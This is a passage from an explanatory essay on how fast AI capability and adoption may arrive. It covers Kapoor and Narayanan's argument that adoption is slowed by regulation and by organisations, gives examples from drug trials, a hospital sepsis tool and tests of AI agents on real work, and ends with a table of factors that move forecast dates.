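The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will transform society no faster than people and organisations can adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think many AI executives wrongly assume that a sufficiently capable machine will overcome every other obstacle.

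Their main example is medicine. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because regulators need to know that a drug is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes seven. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the total falls only from 11 years to 7.4.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how slowly AI spreads where mistakes are dangerous. It discusses a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

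Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models some of its own staff's work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

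These results are evidence of what AI can do as well as how it is used. A model that can prove hard theorems but can't do an ordinary analyst's job doesn't yet meet Amodei's or Hassabis's description of what is coming. But the tests cover only current models, and AI has passed many tests within a year or two of failing them.

Slow organisations are less of an obstacle to AI research itself. An AI company can use a new model internally on the day it finishes training, without asking a regulator or persuading a customer. So an automated researcher could arrive on time while most hospitals and law firms still work much as they did before.

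The other obstacles can also change. Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask whether drug testing could go faster, for instance by running more of it on computers. A government that wanted the benefits sooner could change the rules, and very capable AI might help design better trials. But somebody would still have to agree to each change, much as driverless taxis needed permission city by city and state by state.

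### Which way each difference moves a date

The effects in this table are relative to the date a listener would get by applying a slippage ratio from cars or fusion.

| Difference | Dates for capability | Dates for wide use |
|---|---|---|
| People can catch AI's mistakes | Little effect | Earlier for supervised work; little effect for AI working alone |
| AI's progress follows measured trends | Slightly earlier over a year or two; wider uncertainty after that | Little effect |
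| AI companies can try again quickly | Earlier than fusion; unclear compared with cars | Little effect |
| AI speeds up AI research | Earlier, perhaps by years, unless computing power or judgment runs short | Slightly earlier |
| AGI has no agreed test | Wider uncertainty | Wider uncertainty |
| AI has to fit into every kind of organisation | Little effect | Later |
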